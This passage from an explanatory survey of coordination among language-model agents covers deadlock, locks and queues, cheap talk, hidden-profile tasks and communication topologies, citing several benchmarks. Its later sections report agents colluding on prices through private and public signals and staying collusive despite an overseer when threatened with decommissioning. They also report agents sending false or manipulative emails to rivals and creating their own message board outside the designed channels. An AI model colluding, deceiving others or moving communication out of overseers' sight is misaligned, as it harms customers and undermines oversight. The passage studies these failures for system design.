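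$$(W_{\text{team}} - W_{\text{single}})_{\text{divisible}} - (W_{\text{team}} - W_{\text{single}})_{\text{sequential}}.$$

Kim and colleagues' comparison of finance and PlanCraft doesn't isolate the effect of dependence between steps, because the benchmarks also differ in subject, tools and the single agent's starting score. Their task complexity scores for the two are nearly equal, at 0.407 and 0.419, and they based those scores partly on how teams had performed. A more direct test would take the same financial questions and rewrite some so that each search depends on the answer to the previous one, keeping the documents, tools and token limits the same. The single agent would need to score about equally on both versions, since a lower starting score would leave the team more room to improve.

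## Turns, locks and queues for shared resources

Agents working on separate parts of a job may still need the same test machine, database record or account. Contention occurs when several of them need the same limited resource at the same time. Operating system designers have dealt with this problem since the 1960s, when computers began to run several programs at once, and most of the remedies now used for AI agents come from their work.

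### The dining philosophers

Computer scientists usually explain deadlock, the worst result of contention, with a puzzle Edsger Dijkstra devised in the 1960s. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, no forks remain, and every philosopher waits for a neighbour who is also waiting. Nobody eats, although there were enough forks for two of them to eat at the same time.

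A deadlock can occur only when four conditions hold together. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani set them out in a survey in 1971:

- Mutual exclusion: only one agent can use a resource at a time.
- Hold and wait: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- No preemption: nobody can take a resource from the agent that holds it.
- Circular wait: the agents wait for one another in a closed loop.

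Removing any one condition prevents deadlock, so each remedy can be understood by the condition it removes.

Numbering the resources and taking them in order prevents circular wait. Suppose the forks are numbered 1 to 5 and every philosopher must pick up the lower-numbered fork first. A philosopher holding one fork then waits only for a higher-numbered one. A closed loop of waiting philosophers is impossible, because the fork numbers would have to rise at every step and still return to the first number. The philosopher between forks 5 and 1 and the neighbour between forks 1 and 2 must both start with fork 1. One of them gets it and the other waits without a fork, so the five can never hold one fork each.

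Taking turns removes hold and wait if each turn is long enough for a philosopher to pick up both forks, eat and put them down. If a turn allows only one move, the philosophers can still pick up their left forks one after another and reach the same deadlock. Even short turns give some protection, because the last philosopher can see that four forks are taken and may leave the fifth on the table.

A timeout removes the third condition, no preemption, by forcing a philosopher who has waited too long to put down the first fork. But if all five began together, they will give up together and may reach for the same forks again. This is a livelock, in which agents stay busy without making progress.

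An arbiter is a program or agent that grants resources on request. It can remove hold and wait by granting a philosopher both forks or neither. It can also prevent circular wait by letting only four of the five philosophers sit down. If each of the four holds one fork, the fifth fork lies beside at least one of them, who can take it and eat. Computer scientists call this kind of limit admission control.

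None of these remedies removes mutual exclusion. To do that, a designer has to give every agent its own copy of the resource. This is possible with files, at the risk of edit conflicts when someone combines the copies, but not with a single live system such as a company's production database.

### Language models at the table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) had language models play the dining philosophers, with the same model in every seat. At each step, an agent could see who held its two forks and chose to grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it held or wait. An agent with both forks ate automatically and then released them. An episode lasted up to 30 steps. In simultaneous play, all the agents chose at once, and if two reached for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent got it. In sequential play, the agents moved in a fixed order, and each saw the result of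 the previous move.

The table shows the results for groups of five that could not send messages. The three models at the top played 20 episodes in each mode, and the others played 30. The random player chose its legal moves at random.

| Model | Deadlock, simultaneous | Meals per step, simultaneous | Deadlock, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 | 60% |
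| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random player | 13% | 0.30 | 0% |

In simultaneous play, every model deadlocked at least as often as the random player. GPT-5.2's deadlock rate was closest to the random player's, and with so few episodes the difference could be due to chance. The deadlock rate is also an imperfect measure of how much a group got done. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 deadlocked at least twice as often as GPT-5.2 but ate about as often. The benchmark counts a deadlock whenever every fork is taken and no agent holds two, even though any agent could end the deadlock by releasing a fork.

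Sequential play eliminated deadlocks for three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed by waiting too much. It waited on about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and many of its episodes ran out of time without a true circular wait.

The comparison between the two modes probably makes taking turns look better than it is. The paper describes a sequential step both as one philosopher's move and as a full round of moves. The random players' meals per step fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in sequential play, which fits a single move per step. If each step was a single move, sequential groups made about a fifth as many moves and had fewer chances to deadlock. The scoring is also unclear. The paper says an episode counts as a deadlock if time runs out before every philosopher has eaten a target number of meals, but the five random players together ate only about 1.4 meals per sequential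 episode and still had a deadlock rate of 0%.

In a follow-up with newer models, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), Hasan and BusiReddyGari let the agents move one at a time in an order that changed every round. Groups of five still deadlocked in 10% of episodes with Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% with GPT-5.4. These rates are not directly comparable with those in DPBench, because eating and putting down a fork now took separate moves and an episode had only five rounds. They do confirm that agents can still deadlock when each turn is a single move. A smaller model, Mistral-Small 24B, avoided deadlock in 83% of episodes but never ate a meal.

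### Messages, memory and group size

DPBench also tested several changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often. One round of messages before each simultaneous move only reduced deadlocks from 90% of episodes to 87%. With three rounds there were no deadlocks in 20 episodes, and with five rounds there was one. The three-round result is still consistent with a true deadlock rate as high as 16%. Llama 4 Maverick deadlocked more often with one round of messages (93%) than without messages (77%), though this difference may be due to chance.

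A likely reason is that in a single round all the agents announce their plans at the same time and cannot revise them after reading the others'. With more rounds, one agent can offer to wait and another can rely on the offer. The agents did what they had announced 76% of the time. Three rounds required four to five times as many calls to the model.

Letting the agents see the previous three or five steps had no detectable effect, with deadlock rates of 85% and 90%. Past collisions give identical agents no basis for deciding which of them should give way next time.

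With ten philosophers instead of five, the deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77% to 17% for Llama 4 Maverick. Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain that in the larger group, a full deadlock requires all ten agents to hold one fork each. A rough calculation supports this. If five Gemini agents have the same chance $q$ of deadlocking at each of 30 steps, an overall rate of 90% implies that $q$ is about 0.074. A deadlock among ten agents requires twice as many choices to coincide, so if the choices are independent, the chance per step is about $q^2$, or 0.0055. Over 30 steps that gives 15%, close to the measured 10%.

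Gemini 2.5 Flash also avoided deadlock in all 20 episodes when the prompt included a rule that even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. This rule is an agent intervention, so it can fail if some agents ignore it. DPBench did not test the corresponding environment change, which would block any grab in the wrong order.

### Why copies of one model collide

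The philosophers' problem comes from symmetry. Five agents with the same model, the same instructions and the same kind of situation will tend to make the same choice, but a fork is useful only if neighbours choose differently. People in the same position usually differ in habits, speed or patience, and these differences can settle who goes first.

Agents given the same task can make the same choices. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build a game together, 18 of the 30 that started at the same time gave their branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

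A single agent benefits from asking more often because it is more likely to be there when a place opens. When every agent does so, none gains an advantage and the requests use up capacity. Agents from different developers with different histories would probably vary more, as Anthropic notes, but agents facing the same situation may still act much more alike than people would.

Agents running on the same model can still fail to coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested a game in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and its partner must guess which. The first agent can turn on a lamp for free, but the two have not agreed which animal the light stands for. It can also spend 5 points to show its partner the animal, which is the safest choice because a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. GPT-5.2 showed the animal about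 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the lamp for both cats and dogs, so the light carried no information.

If agents conflict only because they choose the same name, the environment can give each one a different number to add to its name. When only one agent can have the resource, the designer needs to set an order, appoint an arbiter or add randomness.

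### Breaking ties by chance

Suppose $n$ agents want one slot, and an attempt succeeds only if nobody else tries in the same round. If each agent tries with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that exactly one tries is

$$P = np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

With 30 agents that always try, $p = 1$ and $P = 0$, however long they continue. If each tries with probability 1/30, then

$$P = \left(\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^{29} \approx 0.37.$$

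No agent tries in about 36% of rounds, and two or more collide in about 26%. On average, the first success takes 2.7 rounds. No other value of $p$ gives a higher chance of success, and for very large groups that chance approaches $1/e$, also about 0.37.

Random attempts take longer than a queue. If every agent leaves after one success and those remaining always set $p$ to 1 divided by their number, serving all 30 takes about 76 rounds on average, compared with 30 for a queue. The agents also have to know roughly how many rivals they have in order to choose $p$. If 30 agents each try with probability 1/2, the chance that exactly one tries in a given round is about 3 in 100 million.

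Agents that don't know how many others are competing for a resource can use exponential backoff, in which each agent waits a random time after a collision and doubles the range of possible waits after every further collision. The range grows until it is wide enough for the number of agents. The random part of the wait has to grow too, because agents that all wait 8 seconds plus a random fraction of a second will return almost together. It is safer for a program to draw the random number than for the model to choose it, since copies of a model may favour the same numbers.

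### Queues for a shared model service

Agents often share one account with the company that runs their model, and the account limits requests per minute. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) noticed the problem when they ran 11 Claude Code agents on one account and three failed with connection errors, after using about 45,000 tokens each. Their paper, *HiveMind*, describes a program that sits between the agents and the service. It limits how many requests can be active at once, tracks the rate limits, and retries failed requests so that the errors never reach the agents. When the service slows down or returns errors, the program halves the number of active requests, then raises it in small steps as conditions improve. Internet connections have long used this method of adjustment to avoid congestion.

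In tests with 10 to 50 simulated agents, between 73% and 100% failed without the program, and between 0% and 18% failed with it. With five agents, none failed with or without it. Agyemang and colleagues then switched off parts of the program in a simulation of the original incident with 11 agents. Seven agents failed with retries switched off. With only admission control, which limits the number of active requests, nine failed, compared with eight in the main test without the program. Admission control did not help by itself because the simulated service also produced random errors, and a single error made an agent fail.

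These results come from a mock service and mock agents that made a fixed series of calls, so they are weak evidence of whether real agents would finish their tasks. The mock agents also did not retry on their own. Agyemang and colleagues argue that if agents retried separately, their requests would all arrive at once and overload the service again, but they did not test agents that retry after random delays. Two tests with real local models produced no failures with or without the program, because the models' servers already queued requests.

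Three other systems apply similar controls to different resources without changing the agents. *CONCUR* (2026) limits how many agents run at once when they share a model's working memory, and *TideSand* (2026) delays an agent's command until the machine has the capacity to run it. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026) reports a fairness score near 0.99 when tokens are the scarce resource.

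### Locks and transactions on live systems

Databases use locks to stop programs from interfering with one another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that locks cause long waits among language-model agents, because an agent may think for seconds or minutes between actions that take milliseconds. While it thinks, other agents cannot use the data it has locked, and any unlocked data it has read may change. Yang and colleagues argue that many failures usually blamed on poor communication are really conflicts over shared data. In the slides for *Position*, they add that better models will not solve the problem, because conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows. This may overstate the case, since a better model can check again before it acts, but an agent cannot account for a change it has no way to see.

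*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. In one case, a faulty update has put the wrong software version on three services in a cluster of machines. One agent has to find and repair every affected service, while another has to create a trial copy of one of them. The repair agent lists the services before the trial copy exists, and the second agent copies one of them before it is repaired. Both report success, but the trial copy still runs the wrong version. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the trial copy would have ended up with the correct version.

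The experiment had ten cases, each with two agents whose tasks conflicted, and ten trials of each case under every method. All the agents used a low-cost model, DeepSeek v4 flash. Agents working at the same time without coordination finished about 1.5 times as fast as agents working one after the other, but only 13% of their trials ended correctly.

Lyu and colleagues first tested two-phase locking, a standard database method. Several agents can read the same item, but writing to it requires an exclusive lock, and each agent keeps its locks until it finishes. Locking removed most errors, but it also removed nearly all the gain in speed, leaving the agents only 1.04 times as fast as working in sequence. The agents began by reading widely, and then each needed to write something another had read, so they deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average. To break each deadlock, a detector had to choose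 one agent, undo its work and start it again.

The paper also tested optimistic transactions, in which agents work without locks and a conflict forces one of them to start over. This ran at 0.93 times the speed of working in sequence and used 1.83 times as many tokens because agents had to repeat so much work.

Lyu and colleagues' own method gives the agents a fixed order at the start but lets them work at the same time. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, the later agent gets a notice and repairs only the affected part of its work. For the trial copy, this meant changing one setting. The fixed order prevents endless corrections. Without it, if one agent must keep $x$ at half of $y$ and another must keep $y$ at half of $x$, each would have to respond to every correction the other made. The method was 1.4 times as fast as working in sequence and used 1.15 times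 as many tokens. It failed in 5 of 100 trials, when an agent wrongly judged that a notice did not matter.

Lyu and colleagues designed every pair to conflict, so the pairs show what happens when agents conflict but not how often they do in practice. They were also testing their own system, with one model and only two agents at a time. A program can protect only the data it can detect agents using. Lyu and colleagues cite a measurement from another system, S-Bus, which could not detect 74% of agents' reads in a set of software repairs.

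Few controlled tests have so far studied locks, queues and transactions with real language-model agents. Theory gives good reason to expect these remedies to prevent deadlock, but there is much less evidence about how much work agents complete under them.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Waiting | Fairness | Need for an arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered resources | An agent may hold one resource idle while it waits for the next | Depends on who wins ties | None if all agents obey; otherwise a program must enforce the order |
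| Full turns | Everyone waits for the slowest, even when their needs do not overlap | Equal numbers of turns | Something must pass the turn on |
| Timeouts | Interrupted agents repeat work | Slow agents lose their resources most often | Something must be able to release a resource |
| Random delays | Some slots go unused | Equal chances, but some agents have long runs of bad luck | None |
| Arbiter | Every request waits for a decision | Depends on the arbiter's rule | Complete |

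Preventing deadlock can leave the results very unequal. DPBench scores fairness by how evenly meals are spread, with 1 meaning that everyone ate equally. Among the conditions with five philosophers, the instruction about which fork to take first produced the most meals, 0.73 per step, but its fairness score was only 0.41, close to the 0.40 that would result if two philosophers shared all the meals equally. The rule for ties probably contributed, because the lower-numbered philosopher won every contested fork. Telling the agents to wait at random was somewhat fairer, at 0.51, but produced only 0.28 meals per step. Three rounds of messages produced 0.56 meals per step with a fairness score of 0.69, but required additional calls.

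Timeouts are harder to set for language-model agents than for ordinary programs, because an agent silent for two minutes may have crashed or may still be thinking. A short timeout can release the lock while the agent still expects to use the resource, letting a second agent start on it, while a long timeout keeps other agents waiting after a crash. Some actions, such as sending a payment, also can't be undone if the system interrupts an agent, so Lyu and colleagues' method delays them until every earlier agent has finished.

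An arbiter can prevent collisions and apply any fairness rule the designer chooses, but all the agents stop if it fails. Its rule can also leave some agents waiting indefinitely. HiveMind, for example, serves urgent tasks first and, among equally urgent ones, those likely to use the fewest tokens. A long, low-priority task could wait forever if shorter or more urgent ones kept arriving, because HiveMind does not raise a task's priority as it waits.

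## Letting agents talk, and when talking fails

A lock or queue sets the order in which agents act, while a message channel leaves them to work it out themselves. Most of what they send each other is cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and don't bind the sender. An agent that announces "I will wait" can still grab the fork. A message helps only if the other agents receive it in time, have reason to believe it and use it well.

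### When to believe a free message

In the stag hunt described earlier, a hunter chooses stag only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. Suppose one hunter can first say "stag". If the other believes this and hunts stag, the speaker does best by hunting stag too, because it gets 4 instead of 3. A speaker who plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the other does, so it has no reason to say "stag", and the listener can believe the message. The economist Joseph Farrell showed in 1987 that messages that don't change the payoffs can still help players settle on one of several equilibria.

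In 1990, the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that this fails under slightly different payoffs. Suppose that two hunters who both chase hares get in each other's way, so that each gets only 2:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 2 |

Both hunters still do best when they both hunt stag, and both hunting hare is still an equilibrium. But a hunter who plans to hunt hare now wants the other to hunt stag, because it then gets 3 instead of 2. It will say "stag" whatever it plans to do, so the listener learns nothing from the message. A listener who thought the other was 60% likely to hunt stag should still think so after hearing it. Hunting stag is now the better choice only if that probability is above 2/3, so the listener hunts hare.

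*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". It also describes the opposing view of Farrell and Rabin, who suspect that talk will work even in this game. They argue that some people tell the truth despite an incentive to lie. Language models may or may not do the same.

In theory, talk helps even less in a pure social dilemma. An agent can promise to take only its share of the fish, but it gains by taking more whether or not the others believe the promise.

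Agents can also send messages about facts. In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Sally knows her own ability, and a company called Rayco must decide whether to offer her a demanding or an undemanding job. If Sally wants the demanding job only when she can do it well, Rayco can believe what she says about her ability. If she wants it regardless, Rayco learns nothing from her claim. Agents with a common goal have no reason to mislead one another, so in theory they can share facts and be believed.

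### Why confirmations never settle the matter

A message may also fail to arrive. Computer scientists illustrate this with two generals on opposite hills, who can defeat the enemy in the valley between them only by attacking together. They communicate by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. If General A sends "attack at dawn" and the message arrives, General B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows. B can send a confirmation, but then B doesn't know whether it arrived.

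A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No number of confirmations can make the generals' plan common knowledge. Suppose they had a method that always made them act alike, with both attacking after some exchange of messages and neither attacking if no message arrived. In the shortest exchange after which both attack, the sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so that general attacks either way. The receiver must then attack even without the message, since otherwise the sender would attack alone. A shorter exchange would therefore have been enough, which is a contradiction, so no such method exists.

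The generals can still make a failure unlikely. Suppose each message has a 90% chance of arriving, independently of the others. If A sends one message and attacks without waiting for a reply, both attack 90% of the time and A attacks alone 10% of the time. If A waits for a confirmation, both attack 81% of the time, B attacks alone 9% of the time, and neither attacks 10% of the time. The confirmation mostly shifts the risk of attacking alone from A to B. If A instead sends three copies of the original message and attacks without waiting for a reply, the chance that it attacks alone falls to 0.1%.

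Messages between AI agents on one system seldom disappear, but timing causes a similar problem. An agent reads a message only at its next step, and the sender may have to act before knowing whether the message has been read. If all the agents write at the same time, none can take the others' messages into account, which is probably why a single round of messages helped the dining philosophers so little. A designer can allow several rounds, or have a program block an agent's action until the agent has read its messages.

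### One word in the stag hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested the effect of communication on four language models playing a stag hunt. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. An agent that hunted hare always got 3, and an agent that hunted stag got nothing if any other agent hunted hare. In one version, each agent could send the group a single word before choosing. With four different models, the cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% with them. With two pairs of models, each pair from the same family, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. The agents soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Less specific words, such as "together", worked less well.

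This game is an easy case for communication because the payoff for hunting hare is the same whatever the others do, so no agent gains by misleading them. The agents also need only modest confidence in each other to cooperate. Hunting stag is the better choice if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30%. If they decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to hunt stag.

The two versions also used different prompts. With messages, agents had instructions to send a word that would help them coordinate, then to consider whether the others' words signalled an intent to cooperate. Without messages, their instructions were to weigh the risk of coordination failure. Some of the improvement may come from the prompt wording. A better comparison would use the same prompts in both versions but replace the words agents receive with random ones in one of them.

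*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), a follow-up with the same four models, shows how much the prompt's wording can matter. When the agents could exchange one word, all four hunted stag in 77% of rounds. With the number of players removed from the prompt, they did so in every round. The paper also tested restricted networks, but every agent saw every message in both of these conditions.

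El Mir and colleagues then replaced one agent with a program that always announced "stag" and hunted hare. The other agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. They earned an average of 1.5 points per round, half what they would have earned by always hunting hare. A false message can therefore leave a group worse off than no message. The program gained nothing by lying, since it would have received 3 points anyway, so the result is more relevant to faulty or hostile agents than to agents that only try to score highly.

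### Promises in a social dilemma

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested talk in a public goods game. Each of four agents received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put in a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each contributed token returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the agent who gave it. After seeing the contributions, an agent could pay one token to take three from another.

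With one-word messages, agents contributed 71% of their tokens instead of 48%, but their average payoff over the game fell from 184 to 128 tokens. At these contribution rates, each agent would have earned about 258 tokens over ten rounds without messages and 285 with them if no one had been punished. Punishment must therefore have reduced the average payoff by about 74 tokens without messages and 157 with them. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that had signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

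When the experimenters multiplied the pot by 4 instead of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%. But with four agents, this multiplier returns every contributed token in full to the agent that gave it, so agents lose nothing by contributing and the game is no longer a social dilemma. Madmoun and Lahlou used this version to test newer models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and messages raised contributions from 0% to 100%. That test doesn't show that talk makes those models cooperate when they would lose tokens by contributing.

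Anthropic also let agents talk in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. Simulations of shared fisheries and pastures pose a similar problem.

### Hidden profiles

Agents with a common goal can also fail if they discuss the wrong facts. In a hidden-profile task, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong choice, while combining the facts known only to individual members would reveal the right one. Psychologists have used these tasks to study human groups since the 1980s.

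Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose a place of safety. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one thing the others don't:

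- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together imply that the bridge will flood, and the last two that the tunnel is probably blocked. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice. No single fact rules out a route, so an agent may not realize that its own fact is important.

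On three tasks of this kind, agents running GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion, 23.3% afterwards, and 73.3% when they had all the facts from the start. The figures for people were 12.5%, 38.5% and 60.4%. Discussion helped both agents and people, but both still did much worse than when they had all the facts. This agrees with a 2012 meta-analysis of human studies, cited in *Consilience* (2026), which found that groups talked much more about shared facts than about facts only one member knew.

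Li and colleagues then tested 15 models on 65 tasks. When the facts were divided among a group of agents, the group chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The agents could use a hidden fact once somebody mentioned it, but they rarely considered that others might have unshared facts. Nobody had told them that their information differed. Larger groups did worse, and more structured communication improved the results substantially.

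GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept those that it usually solved with all the facts but seldom solved with only some of them. This guarantees that the agents needed each other's facts. The researchers did not select tasks by what happened after the agents talked, so the selection doesn't guarantee that discussion would fail.

Anthropic ran a similar test in which groups of four discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then chose one by majority vote. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, while groups running other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model, so chance can't explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the others. The groups running other models did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing because the shared facts misled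 them and discussion did not correct this.

Mythos 5's high score suggests that better models can overcome much of the problem. Li and colleagues tested older models and found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. In both studies, giving all the facts to one agent worked better than discussion, so designers who can do this probably should for now.

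Telling agents to trust one another more could make them easier to deceive. In another Anthropic test, an agent had to make routing decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 continued to make about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Anthropic points out that making agents more trusting will lead them to believe liars more often, while making them more sceptical will lead them to ignore more often the only member of a group with the decisive fact.

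### Sharing data without getting the answer

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could combine information when they knew that each had only part of it. The data for 30 computing tasks was divided among 2 to 100 agents. The simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number, required one agent to collect a result from each of the others. The hardest, such as sorting a long list, required information to pass between all of them. Depending on the run, the agents communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, and they chose what to share and when.

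In 1,620 runs, the average share of agents that submitted the right answer was 36.9% with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next-80B. Broadcasts worked best for DeepSeek and direct messages for the other two. The agents often chose sensible recipients for their messages. For example, when looking for the largest number, they sent nearly everything to one agent, which is efficient.

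Liu and colleagues also gave the complete data to a single agent. The table shows the success rates, in percent, for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Number of agents the data was meant for | Simplest tasks, single agent | Simplest tasks, team | Hardest tasks, single agent | Hardest tasks, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 76.7 | 51.3 | 60.0 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 |

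The amount of data grew with the number of agents, which explains why the single agent also did worse further down the table, but the team did worse than the single agent at every size. The test was demanding in that every agent had to submit the complete answer, while a real team would usually need only one correct copy.

The paper concludes that the agents often had enough information but failed to combine it. Part of its evidence is that partial scores were much higher than success rates. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek's partial score was 88% and its success rate was 62%. But the partial score gives credit for answers close to the correct one, and an agent can get close while still missing some of the data. The gap could therefore come from missing information or from mistakes in using it.

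Of about 300 runs that the researchers classified, 112 included an agent that answered before hearing from enough others, 90 ended with agents giving different answers, and 86 included an agent that received all the data but calculated incorrectly. Some runs had more than one of these problems. One agent answered too early, after contacting only 28 of 100 agents.

A program could prevent some early answers by rejecting any that an agent submits before it has received data from every other agent. That would not help with the 86 runs in which an agent had everything it needed and still made a mistake. All three models were open-weight, and none was among the strongest available in 2026, so newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

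### Sellers who can talk

A channel can also help competing agents collude. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a repeated Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers choose the cheapest. Every seller paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public price list.

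A simple example shows how sellers can keep prices high without talking. Suppose four sellers buy a product for 10, sell it for 14 and share 100 customers equally. Each earns 100 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 gets all the customers and earns 399, but only until the others respond. If they respond by charging 10 from then on, nobody earns anything more. Let $\delta$ be the chance that the game continues after each round. Keeping the price at 14 earns

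$$100 + 100\delta + 100\delta^2 + \cdots = \frac{100}{1-\delta}$$

on average, which is more than 399 if $\delta$ is above about 0.75. With eight sellers, the threshold is about 0.875. The sellers need to see one another's prices for this to work, but they don't need to send messages.

Talk can still help them choose a price. If the game is likely enough to continue, the same threat can support many prices above cost, so the sellers have to coordinate on one, much as players do in the stag hunt. A message such as "nobody below 14" can settle the choice at once. Without messages, one seller can raise its price and wait to see whether the others follow.

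Competition drives sellers of the same product toward one price, so identical prices don't prove collusion. The relevant measure is how far the price is above cost. Anthropic's experiment shows that agents still matched prices without direct channels, but Anthropic published no price levels for the games with or without them, so we can't tell whether removing the channels lowered what customers paid.

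### Would closing the channel work?

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) measured prices with and without a communication channel. Five sellers, who each valued a lot of metal at $80, traded for 30 rounds with five buyers who valued it at $100. The competitive price was $90. All the agents ran GPT-4.1, and each condition had ten sessions.

The average trade price was $90.52 (95% confidence interval $88.06 to $92.87) when sellers could message one another and $87.71 ($86.18 to $89.69) when they could not. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Asking prices show a clearer pattern. With messages, they stayed above the competitive level on average and became more similar over time. Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds, although their written reasoning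 still showed some tendency to cooperate.

This supports closing the channel more than Anthropic's experiment does. Differences between the markets may explain the results. Buyers in the auction were also agents and could hold out for a lower price, while customers in the Bertrand game bought from the cheapest seller. Higher prices did not bring the auction's sellers more profit. They earned an average total of $451 with messages and $613 without, though these figures varied widely between sessions.

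An alternative is to leave the channel open and monitor it. Agrawal and colleagues told the sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. The average price fell to $86.24. But monitoring made almost no difference when the sellers also received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if they failed to maintain healthy profit margins. Under that threat, the average price was $96.16 with the overseer and $96.26 without. The pressure to earn more had a larger effect on the price than the channel did.

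Using different kinds of agents may also weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of similar, patient agents kept prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, and that differences between agents generally weakened this collusion. Differences in model size could have the opposite effect, because the smaller model sometimes followed the larger one's price. In the auction, the average price was $91.44 with GPT-4.1 alone, $89.37 with a mix of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $88.63 with Claude alone, so the mixed group's lower price may have come from adding Claude rather than from mixing models.

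Closing a channel also prevents useful messages. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. A language model read the emails, and a program checked their factual claims against records of the simulation. Together they classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Most of these emails contained false claims. In one case of collusion, an agent proposed common prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

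The agents could also use email to combine their orders and meet a supplier's minimum, which the researchers did not count as misaligned. Banning email would have removed this option too. The study included no runs without email, so it can't show whether a ban would have lowered prices.

Cheap talk theory would predict false claims among rivals when a sender gains by being believed. It doesn't explain why agents were more likely to send a misaligned reply after receiving a misaligned email. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 12.6% chance of misalignment to about 19%. This association doesn't prove that one bad email caused the next, but if it did, blocking false claims early could prevent some later ones. A program could check claims about stock or prices against records and block the false ones, while leaving the channel open for joint orders.

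Agents may also find other ways to communicate. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation created their own message board. An agent can signal to another through anything that it can change and the other can observe, as the sellers in Anthropic's game did with their public prices. To stop this signaling, a designer would have to hide or delay the prices, but customers need to see them to choose the cheapest seller.

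## Who can send messages to whom

A designer can let some pairs of agents write to each other and not others. This choice, called the communication topology, affects how fast information and mistakes spread and how much each agent has to read.

### Five common networks

- Chain: the agents form a line, and each exchanges messages only with the agents next to it.
- Ring: a chain whose two ends are also linked.
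- Star: one agent, the hub, exchanges messages with all the others, who cannot write to one another.
- Tree: a top agent is linked to several agents, each of which may be linked to more agents below it.
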